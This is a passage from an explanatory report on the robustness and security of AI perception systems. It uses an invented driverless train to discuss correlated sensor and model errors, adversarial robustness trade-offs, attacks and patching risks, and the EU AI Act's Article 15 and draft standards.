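Real sensors have more complicated weaknesses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists ways fog combines with faults in cameras, lidar and radar. For example, an unstable lidar scanner in fog can produce irregular, moving blind spots. Fog can also make it even harder to combine measurements from two sensors that are slightly out of alignment.

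The engineers can measure how often the channels fail together, but only from obstacles that the camera missed. To estimate the 30% to within ten percentage points, they would need about 81 misses. If the camera misses one obstacle in 100, they would have to stage about 8,100 encounters, with a realistic share of them in fog.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A cheaper form of redundancy is to run several different networks on the same picture. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested five object detectors on 2,000 pictures from a driving simulator. A single detector got 19% of the objects in an average picture wrong, counting both misses and false alarms. All five were wrong together about 4.4% of the time, compared with about 0.03% if their errors had been independent.

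The choice of second detector made a large difference. Pairing the first detector, YOLOv8n, with an older member of the same family left a shared error rate of 15.6%, so the second detector corrected only a fifth of YOLOv8n's mistakes. FCOS and SSD, two detectors with dissimilar designs, had a shared error rate of only 7.1%. Using one detector with five cameras set slightly apart gave a rate of 9.7%.

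Even when one of the detectors is right, the system still needs a way to identify which one. Nagao and Machida's best single detector had a mean average precision of 0.588, but a majority vote of all five scored only 0.559. When they left out the weakest detector and accepted any object that at least two of the other four found, the score rose to 0.609. When they used two detectors and accepted any object that either one found, three pairs slightly beat the best single detector, scoring up to 0.591. The invented train could avoid a vote by braking whenever any channel reports an obstacle, but this would cause more false alarms.

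Other kinds of model also share errors:

- **Language models.** Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The more accurate models agreed in their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.
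- **Legal questions.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
- **Models that answer questions about pictures.** *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 such models together carried about as much statistical weight as three independent voters.
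- **Image classifiers.** *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten designs on images that record many wavelengths of light. Of the pixels that at least one design got wrong, 30% defeated seven or more.

In the image study, almost all the pixels that every design misclassified belonged to two classes, so at least some shared errors come from inputs that are hard for any model. Changing the network design does little to prevent these errors. Adding a sensor that measures something else may help more, but none of these studies tested that kind of redundancy. They are therefore good evidence against relying on several networks that share a camera, but provide little evidence about pairing a camera with radar.

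Thales advises against using one AI tool to write a system's requirements and another to check them, because the two tools could share a weakness.

### Analysing accidents and attacks together

Fog can cause a shared failure by accident, and an attacker can cause one deliberately. Safety and security engineers have traditionally looked for such causes separately. The car industry's standards require a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) for safety and a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for security. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) proposes running them side by side for neural networks that perceive the road. Both start from the same description of the system and its context. The hazard analysis then produces safety goals, the threat analysis produces security goals, and the engineers compare the two lists.

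On the hypothetical train, the hazard analysis might show that low sun can hide walkers from the camera, and the threat analysis might show that an attacker could hide them with a patterned board. Both findings lead to the goal that the camera alone must never decide that the track is clear. A single radar could address both problems, provided the board does not also fool it.

Fault trees show how smaller events combine into an accident. An "or" gate means any one of the events below it is enough, and an "and" gate means all of them must happen. An attack-fault tree adds the steps of an attack. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of a drone that crashes into a person. A damaged rotor or a loss of control over the flight path could cause the crash. A miscalculation or missing messages can cause the loss of control, and an attacker can make messages go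 missing by flooding the network with traffic.

A fault tree for the invented train would put "both channels miss the walker" at the top, above an "and" gate. If the channels miss independently 1% and 2% of the time, the probability that both miss is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002 per encounter. But if both get software updates from one maintenance server, an intruder who controls the server can disable both, so the intrusion belongs under both sides of the gate. If it had a probability of 0.001 per encounter, the total would rise to about 0.0012, six times the original. A fault tree without attacks would show two separate channels, while a list of attacks might include the server without showing that it defeats the redundancy. The obvious remedy is to update the channels by separate routes with separate keys.

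A tree built around one accident can still omit attacks with a different aim. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that someone might set off a fire alarm to release a lock. Triggering this safety function is only the first step of the attack, so a tree that ends with the alarm omits the theft that follows.

### Why attackers are hard to put in numbers

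The probability of 0.001 for the intruder was an assumption, and the engineers would struggle to replace it with a measurement. They can estimate a worn chip's probability of failure much more accurately, because thousands of similar chips have run under known conditions. They can count the failures and expect next year's rate to be close to this year's. The chip, unlike an intruder, also does not respond to the defences around it.

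An attacker chooses the target, looks for the weakest point and changes methods after a failure. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) argues that probability does not really apply to IT security, because past data cannot be relied on as they often can in safety. A newly discovered vulnerability can change the risk at once. The stronger Rowhammer attack of 2026 raised the risk for GPU owners who had followed the earlier advice to turn on error correction.

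Many security engineers therefore use scores. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) describes a scale from 1 to 5 that combines an attacker's motivation, the difficulty of the attack and the attacker's capability. Capability has seven levels, from amateurs with ready-made tools to the most capable states. Such a score can help engineers decide which threat to deal with first, but it rests on subjective judgment, and multiplying a score of 4 by a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour gives a meaningless result.

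*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) suggests replacing the probability of an attack with its possibility, also a number between 0 and 1. The probabilities of "attack" and "no attack" must add up to 1, but their possibilities can both be 1. This avoids inventing a frequency for attacks, but the result cannot simply be added to the accident rate from worn chips. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) concludes more generally that no single measure adequately unifies safety and security risk.

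The engineers can avoid part of the problem by assuming that an attack succeeds and calculating the consequences. In the invented example, if an intruder blinds the camera, the radar alone misses 2% of walkers, at least in the conditions where the engineers measured that rate. If an intruder controls the update server, nothing remains to stop the train. The engineers can then see which attack needs attention first without estimating how often anyone will try either.

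### One score for several properties

A buyer who has to choose between two detectors may still want a single figure. Researchers in the Confiance.ai programme have proposed a way to calculate one, which Mattioli and colleagues describe in four steps:

1. Arrange the attributes in a tree, with trustworthiness at the root, broad attributes such as dependability as branches, and measurable properties as leaves.
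2. Measure each leaf.
3. Convert each result to a scale from 0, where the property is completely absent, to 1, where it fully satisfies the people concerned.
4. Combine the scores, working up the tree.

Awadid and colleagues give examples of leaves, such as availability and dataset completeness (the share of items that are not missing).

The conversion in the third step can affect the result as much as the weights. A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 100 has a recall of 0.99, and one that misses 1 in 10,000 has a recall of 0.9999. If recall is the score, the two look almost equal, although the first misses a hundred times as many obstacles. If the engineers give a quarter of a point for every tenfold reduction in the miss rate, the scores are 0.5 and 1. Mattioli and colleagues recommend the MACBETH method for building such scales from people's preferences.

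The most common way to combine scores is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by the importance of its property and adds the results. The table applies this method to two invented detectors.

| Property | Weight | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Security | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.780** | **0.775** |

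Detector A scores highest even though it has almost no security, because its high accuracy makes up for it. The sum also assumes that the properties are independent, which Mattioli and colleagues call a major limitation.

They suggest the Choquet integral as an alternative, which gives a weight to every group of properties as well as to each property alone. It counts the lowest score in full, because all the properties reach at least that level. It then adds each further step, multiplied by the weight of the group that reaches it. Suppose the engineers decide that accuracy and robustness are worth little without security. They give the two together a weight of only 0.4, and accuracy alone 0.3:

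> A: 0.10 × 1 + (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.4 + (0.98 − 0.90) × 0.3 = 0.444

> B: 0.75 × 1 + (0.80 − 0.75) × 0.3 = 0.765

Detector B is now clearly ahead. If the group weights were 0.8 and 0.5, the sums of the original weights, the same formula would give the weighted sums in the table. Group weights add flexibility, but someone has to justify all of them, and six attributes form 62 groups, not counting the full set. In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues described this fourth step as work in progress.

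The Choquet integral reduces compensation but does not remove it. Detector A would still pass if the pass mark were 0.4. A minimum threshold for each property prevents this. If every score had to be at least 0.6, detector A would fail on security, whatever its accuracy.

Thresholds particularly suit critical systems because some properties depend on others. If an intruder can replace detector A's weights, the train may no longer be running the network whose accuracy was measured at 0.98. Thresholds also let engineers keep the original units. It is easier to debate whether one missed person in 10,000 is acceptable than whether a score of 0.7 is. Thales, whose researchers helped to develop the scoring method, acknowledges that trustworthiness itself has no units.

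Thresholds also have drawbacks. With a threshold of 0.60, a detector that scores 0.59 fails and one that scores 0.60 passes, though the difference may be measurement error. Thresholds also do not distinguish a design that far exceeds the minimum from one that barely meets it, so a combined score remains useful for choosing among designs that pass. Finally, separate limits do not cover failures that happen together. In the fog example, the camera and radar could each meet a limit of 2% missed obstacles while the train missed 15 times as many obstacles as the designers had calculated. The railway therefore also needs a limit for the whole system and tests of both channels in the same fog.

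## Where the properties conflict

Setting a minimum for every property works only if some design can meet all the minimums at once, but improving one property often makes another worse. Wing (2020) notes in *Trustworthy AI* that machine learning researchers treat accuracy as the gold standard, and argues that trustworthy AI requires exploring the trade-offs among properties. Better methods may remove some of these conflicts, but others would remain whatever methods engineers used.

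### Accuracy and robustness

More accurate networks can be easier to attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 image classifiers. According to its fitted formula, the change to a picture needed to fool a classifier with 80% accuracy is about half as large as for one with 70%. Adversarial training makes attacks harder. At each training step, engineers search for the small change to a picture that misleads the network most, then train the network on the altered picture. But networks trained this way usually do worse on unaltered pictures.

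*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that this loss may be unavoidable. Its proof uses an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature matches the right class in 95% of cases and has the opposite value in the rest. Many weak features vary randomly around a mean slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

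Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature, which indicates the right class 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A single weak feature indicates the right class only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by up to 0.06, the weak features look as if they came from the other class, and the accuracy of their average falls to 0.13%. The strong feature barely changes, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still right 95% of the time.

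No compromise between the two gets far. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong in only 1% of cases. The strong feature is wrong in 5%, so the classifier must follow the weak features against it in at least four fifths of those cases. An attacker can create the same disagreement in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot tell the difference, so it follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time and is wrong. At this limit it also gets the other 5% wrong, because every feature there now points to the wrong class. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ:

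> accuracy under attack ≤ pδ / (1 − p)

More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real pictures of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the closest two pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart. Attackers in the usual tests can change each pixel by only 0.031, or 8 grey levels. Any change smaller than 0.106 leaves a picture closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that chose the nearest class would be right with or without such an attack. The artificial task has no such gap, because the random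 features of its two classes overlap.

The argument shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists for such data, but engineers still have to find it from limited examples. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that this is the main difficulty. Under attack, one adversarially trained network classified 93% of its training pictures correctly but only 44% of new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed such gaps. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one method's accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4% and also improved its ordinary accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise stresses how much training data robust classification needs.

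But present methods do not explain the whole gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the networks and training sets become. They estimated from a small test that people also reach only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. This weakens the argument from distance, since a picture can stop looking like a horse without getting close to any photograph of another animal.

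*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, with ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust network on each of three benchmarks as of July 2026, although the newest entry in the ranking dates from 2024.

| Benchmark | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures |
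|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The best ordinary networks often have better designs or more training data, so robustness does not explain all of the difference between the third and last columns. On ImageNet, the robust networks scored an average of 8.5 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

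The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the robust networks published in 2019 were on average 25 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network of the time. For those published in 2024, the gap was less than 14 points. The effect of robust training on accuracy also depends on the type and size of the network. *RobustART* (2021) reports that a mild form of adversarial training made transformers more accurate on unaltered pictures but convolutional networks less accurate. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) reports that larger networks lost less accuracy, and suggests that even larger ones might close the gap. Much of the conflict on these benchmarks therefore seems to come from current methods.

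Until those improve, an operator has to choose between an ordinary network and a robust one. Suppose the ordinary network is right on 99.5% of unaltered pictures and none of the attacked ones, while the robust network is right on 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones. The robust network gets more pictures right overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of them. Few systems face that many attacks, but overall accuracy is a poor guide for the hypothetical train, because an attacker would choose the pictures that show a person on the track.

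The loss of accuracy may also be concentrated in some classes. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes research in which adversarial training made accuracy and robustness very uneven across groups of data. If the invented detector lost most of its accuracy on people lying down, who are rare in the training pictures, overall recall would hardly change.

### Robustness to attacks and to weather

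Robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten image classifiers, which suggests their robustness depends heavily on how one measures the size of a change.

Resistance to small attacks can also directly conflict with performance in fog. Suppose the walker at 300 metres is 0.5 darker than the background in clear air, on the scale from 0 to 1. Fog reduces contrast exponentially with distance, and by a common definition only 5% is left at the limit of visibility. If visibility is 400 metres, the lowest the invented operational design domain allows, the share left at 300 metres is:

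> 0.05^(300/400) ≈ 0.106

The walker is now only 0.053 darker than the background. A picture halfway between "walker" and "clear track" differs from both by less than 0.027 in every pixel. A detector that ignores every change of up to 0.031 per pixel must therefore give all three pictures the same answer, with or without the walker.

No training method can avoid this, because the conflict comes from the requirement. The engineers could require robustness only to changes of up to 4/255, or 0.016, which leaves enough contrast to detect the walker. They could also raise the minimum visibility, but the train would then run on fewer days. The conflict does not arise in clear air, where the contrast of 0.5 is far larger than the permitted change.

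A robust network may also categorize images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently labeled differently. Ten people then chose between the two labels for each picture. The classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched each person's choice about 86% of the time.

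The four classifiers' average agreement with participants had to be 50%, because two classifiers gave each picture different labels and exactly one of them matched any given person. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They matched individual participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants. The difference shows that robust networks can disagree with people about changes that matter, but not that adversarial training caused the disagreement. Tsipras and colleagues found that the features robust networks learn fit human perception better than those ordinary networks learn.

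### Safety and availability

A runtime monitor that stops the train at the slightest sign of error will catch more of the detector's mistakes but also cause more needless stops. Suppose each stop lasts 10 minutes, the detector misses 10⁻⁵ obstacles per hour, and the fleet of 500 trains runs 2.19 million hours a year. The engineers can choose between two monitor settings. All the figures in the table are invented.

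| Threshold | Misses caught | False stops per running hour | Service lost | Uncaught misses per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.01 | 0.17% | 2.2 |
| Strict | 99% | 0.5 | 7.7% | 0.2 |

The loss of service follows from the availability formula. With the strict threshold, a train runs for 2 hours on average and then stops for 10 minutes (0.167 hours), so its availability is 2/2.167, or 92.3%. With the loose threshold, it runs for 100 hours between false stops, and its availability is 99.83%.

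The strict threshold prevents two more misses a year but causes about a million extra stops. No test of the monitor can settle whether that is worthwhile, because the answer depends on how the railway values a life against delays. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about performance measures in general, since choosing a measure and a pass mark means deciding which errors matter. Its example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well in the general population. A train monitor that never raised an alarm would likewise be right almost all the time.

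Any imperfect monitor involves some trade-off between catching misses and avoiding false stops, but its size depends on the design. A monitor that better distinguished misses from correct answers would catch as many misses with fewer false stops. The railway could also shorten each stop. If staff could check the camera remotely and release the train after one minute, the railway would lose 0.8% of service under the strict threshold instead of 7.7%.

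However, staff who check alarms remotely may become complacent, like the supervisor in Tempe, if they almost never find anyone on the track. With the strict threshold, only about one alarm in 50,000 is real, compared with one in 1,100 with the loose one. Past some point, a stricter threshold could therefore make the railway less safe.

Stopping may also be unsafe. If a train with a fire on board halts in a tunnel, smoke can trap the passengers, and they may have to walk out along the track. Engineers could let the train continue slowly to the exit after a doubtful alarm, which would take 72 seconds in a one-kilometre tunnel at 50 km/h. But if the alarm was correct, the train may hit someone. Engineers have to decide in advance which alarms justify a stop in a tunnel, using the same kind of hazard analysis that Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre needed.

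### Security, availability and certification

Operators fix security holes by installing patches, but a patch can itself cause a failure. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported on a string of technology outages in the United States in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. On 13 November 2026, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Other outages that month affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency.

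The NSA reported that an internal network for classified information went offline on 17 November "during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Some systems did not restart as expected after staff installed the patches. The problems lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

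This case does not explain the others. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer. It did not say what the fix was for, but said that AI had not caused the outage. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that banks had also blamed patches meant to fix flaws that AI had found, but JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that AI helped to find flaws in PHP. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it was still unknown on 18 November whether AI had found the one behind the NSA's maintenance.

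In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports a warning from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Waiting is also risky, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. The Associated Press cites a Google report that attackers now use language models to work backwards from patches to the flaws they fix. On the day of the NSA outage, US authorities urged organisations to install a patch for Java, another widely used programming language.

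Faster attackers are a reason to test a patch for less time before installing it. Suppose a patch installed at once has a 5% chance of stopping the hypothetical fleet, each day of testing halves that chance, and each day of delay adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a successful attack. The sum of the two chances is lowest after four days of testing, at about 1.1%. If attackers become five times as fast, so that each day adds a full percentage point, the sum is lowest after two days, at 3.25%. The calculation shows only the direction of the change, because it treats an attack as no worse than a stopped fleet and the engineers could not measure the daily attack risk.

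Installing the patch on a few trains first would limit any outage it caused. If a defect stops every train, a trial on one train will reveal it. If it stops only one train in 50, a trial on five trains has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, and a trial on 50 has a 64% chance. The rest of the fleet stays unpatched and exposed during the trial.

Patching a critical system also affects its certification, because the tests and proofs in an assurance case are evidence about a particular version. For example, a new version of the library that does the network's arithmetic could change the rounding, as a compiler can. Strictly, the operator then has to repeat the tests. Until they are finished, it must run the old version with the vulnerability, run the new one without full evidence, or stop the trains.

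Better design can make this choice easier. If the software that communicates with the outside world runs in its own isolated part of the computer, engineers can patch it without touching the detector, and the evidence about the detector stays valid as long as the isolation holds. When a patch affects the detector but should not change its arithmetic, they can compare the old and new versions picture by picture, as they did after converting the network. The 30,000 staged encounters, with 24 pictures each, would take 20 hours at ten pictures a second. If the outputs match, the evidence about misses would still apply, but the comparison would not reveal a defect that crashes the computer after a week. A plan for changes agreed in advance, like those the FDA accepts, would also shorten the wait for approval.

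None of these measures removes the conflict entirely, because testing takes time and attackers can use that time.

### Robustness and confidentiality

In some attacks on confidentiality, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular picture was in the training data. These attacks work best when a network behaves differently on its training pictures than on new ones. Adversarial training tends to increase this difference, so it may also make the attacks more effective.

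Yang and colleagues did not study leaks, but their published results allow an estimate. Suppose an attacker has an equal number of training pictures and new pictures and guesses that a picture was in the training data whenever the network classifies it correctly. The guesses are right with probability:

> ½ + ½ × (accuracy on training pictures − accuracy on new pictures)

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 100% of training pictures and 93.8% of new ones correctly, so an attacker guessing which pictures were used in training would be right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Against the adversarially trained network, the attacker can do better by searching for the worst small change to each picture and checking whether the network still classifies it correctly. The network does so for 93.5% of training pictures but only 43.5% of new ones, so the guesses would be right 75% of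 the time.

The estimate assumes that the attacker knows the correct label and can search for the worst change, which is easiest with a copy of the network. A cleverer attack might also succeed more often against the ordinary network. Still, the increase from 53% to 75% is large, and it comes from the same failure to generalise that limits robustness on new pictures. Another robust method, combined with dropout, produced a network with a much smaller gap, 26 points instead of 50, which would reduce the attacker's success to 63%. That network was also more robust on new pictures. The conflict therefore seems to come largely from current training methods, and better generalisation should ease it.

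How much the leak matters depends on the data. In the invented train example, an attacker would learn only that a certain picture of the track was in the training set. If a hospital trained a network on scans of people with a particular disease, learning that a patient's scan was in the training set could reveal the patient's diagnosis.

### Redundancy and security

Extra channels protect against random faults, but each one adds hardware, software and connections that an attacker can use. The effect on security depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to stop the train makes a channel report an obstacle that is not there, while one who wants to hide a person on the track makes it report a clear track. The table compares several hypothetical designs, assuming that an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over any one channel, independently of the others.

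| Design | Chance of stopping the train | Chance of hiding a walker |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 10% |
| Two channels, either can brake | 19% | 1% |
| Three channels, any one can brake | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Three channels, two must agree to brake | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Two channels, either can brake, and taking over one opens the other | 19% | 19% |

When any channel can brake the train, adding channels makes it harder for an attacker to hide a walker but easier to force a needless stop. Requiring two of three channels to agree makes both attacks less likely to succeed than against a single channel, but hiding a walker is then 28 times as likely to succeed as when any of the three can brake. The train also ignores a channel that correctly detects someone if the other two do not.

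In the last design, redundancy makes both attacks easier. If the camera and radar share a network, an intruder who gets in through the radar can also reach the camera, so the second channel adds a way in without adding protection. Separate networks and keys restore the 1%, but someone then has to patch and monitor two systems, and the 19% chance of a false stop remains.

Copies of the detector create a similar problem for confidentiality. If two computers on the train each store the weights, a thief needs to break into only one of them. A second channel that uses radar and conventional software avoids this because it has no copy of the weights.

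## What European law and draft standards require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets legal minimums for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many safety components of products. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Act turns some ethical principles into legally binding requirements for these systems. But Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, and most of the technical standards meant to supply the detail are unfinished.

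### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* has five paragraphs. Papers about the 2021 proposal number them differently because the proposal had only four.

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. It does not define "appropriate", so it does not settle whether the hypothetical detector would be good enough if it missed one person in 10,000.

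Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires suppliers to declare the system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use. Suppliers can choose the measure, so the detector's supplier could declare recall per picture or per encounter, and the two can differ widely. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier has tested.

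Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether in the system or in its surroundings. Its terms are looser than those of the 2004 taxonomy, in which an error is always inside the system, but they plainly cover both a flipped bit and low sun. Taken literally, "as possible" sets no limit, because the supplier could always add another sensor, though this would cause more false stops. A regulator would probably read the phrase together with "appropriate" in paragraph 1.

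The same paragraph lets suppliers achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. It does not require the redundant parts to fail independently, so two networks that share one camera could formally count as redundant.

Paragraph 4 also requires developers of systems that keep learning in service to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement would apply to the invented train if it used its own scores to label pictures and retrained every night. It is less clear whether the requirement would apply if engineers collected the same pictures and released a new version every month, although the feedback loop would be the same.

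Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against these AI-specific problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

Article 15 names only two properties from the 2004 taxonomy, robustness and security. Its requirement of consistent performance comes close to reliability. It covers availability mainly where an attacker could damage it, and it does not mention maintainability. If the invented train stood idle for 500 hours after every fault in its network, that alone would not breach Article 15. The Act's rules on risk management and the laws on particular products cover safety. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, explains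 that the Act complements those laws by addressing risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness.

### The new dates, and the products outside them

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
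|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in recruitment or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling identical ones. The law does not specify when retraining a network counts as a significant change, though retraining can alter many of the network's outputs without changing its design.

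The August 2028 date applies to products in Section A of the Act's first annex, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Trains are in Section B, along with aircraft, cars and, since the amendment, machinery. Article 15 does not apply directly to Section B products, but the laws for each sector are to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". The Commission has to add them for machinery by 2 August 2028, but the amendment sets no such deadline for railways. The supplier of the invented detector therefore has to satisfy railway law, and can use Article 15 as a guide to what that law will probably require.

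### The draft cybersecurity standard

Regulators presume that a system meets a legal requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has published in its Official Journal for this purpose. A supplier can comply without such a standard, but must then show in full how its system meets the requirement.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas. Three of these are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. By October 2026, only one harmonised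 standard, on quality management, had appeared.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is the more advanced of the two that matter most for the detector. CEN-CENELEC circulated the draft in May 2026, and the public comment period in Germany closed on 15 July. The draft includes a warning that it may change and should not yet be called a European Standard.

The draft covers only threats specific to AI, so in the invented train example it would apply to the patterned board but not to a stolen password. A supplier would first describe the system's circumstances, then identify its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, decide which risks are relevant, choose measures, test them and document the results.

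For each of the five problems in Article 15, the draft has one clause on each of five kinds of measure, 25 clauses in all. The table gives invented examples of the five kinds of measure for poisoned training data.

| Measure | Purpose | On the invented train |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep the attack from succeeding | Accept pictures only from the railway's own cameras |
| Detect | Notice an attack or an attempt | Have a second team label a random sample again |
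| Respond | Act once someone has noticed it | Stop training and set aside the suspect pictures |
| Resolve | Remove the cause | Retrain without those pictures and repeat the tests |
| Control | Limit the consequences over time | Let the radar brake regardless of the detector's score |

The division is useful because it makes suppliers plan for cases where prevention fails. Control is the most important measure against the patterned board, because the line is open to the public.

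The testing clause covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, leaks of confidential information and exploitation of the model, as well as red-team tests, in which people act as attackers. It also covers what testers should assume the attacker knows and which events in a system's life call for new tests.

The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for pass thresholds for particular kinds of system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the supplier may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also states that no one can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and it offers no guarantee against every possible attack. Conformity would therefore show that a supplier had followed a sensible process, but not that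 attacks on its system would fail.

The 2026 amendment also points to another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Suppliers whose products fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, can do so by meeting certain conditions in that law. This route does not cover Article 15's accuracy or robustness requirements.

### The robustness standard starts again

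The robustness standard is much further behind. It began as half of prEN 18229-2, a joint standard on accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, lists prEN 18229-2 as a project from May 2025. The comment period on a draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards body ISS.

The joint standard then seems to have been abandoned. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, gave the number 18229-2 to a standard on transparency and listed no robustness standard among the major projects. DIN still uses the old title for Part 2, but its summary of that part now describes transparency. Two new projects, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, began on 4 August 2026. DIN lists no draft of either.

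The split matches the Commission's original request, which treated accuracy and robustness as separate areas. It may also produce a clearer standard, since a detector can do well on one and badly on the other. But the new project started more than a year after the original deadline.

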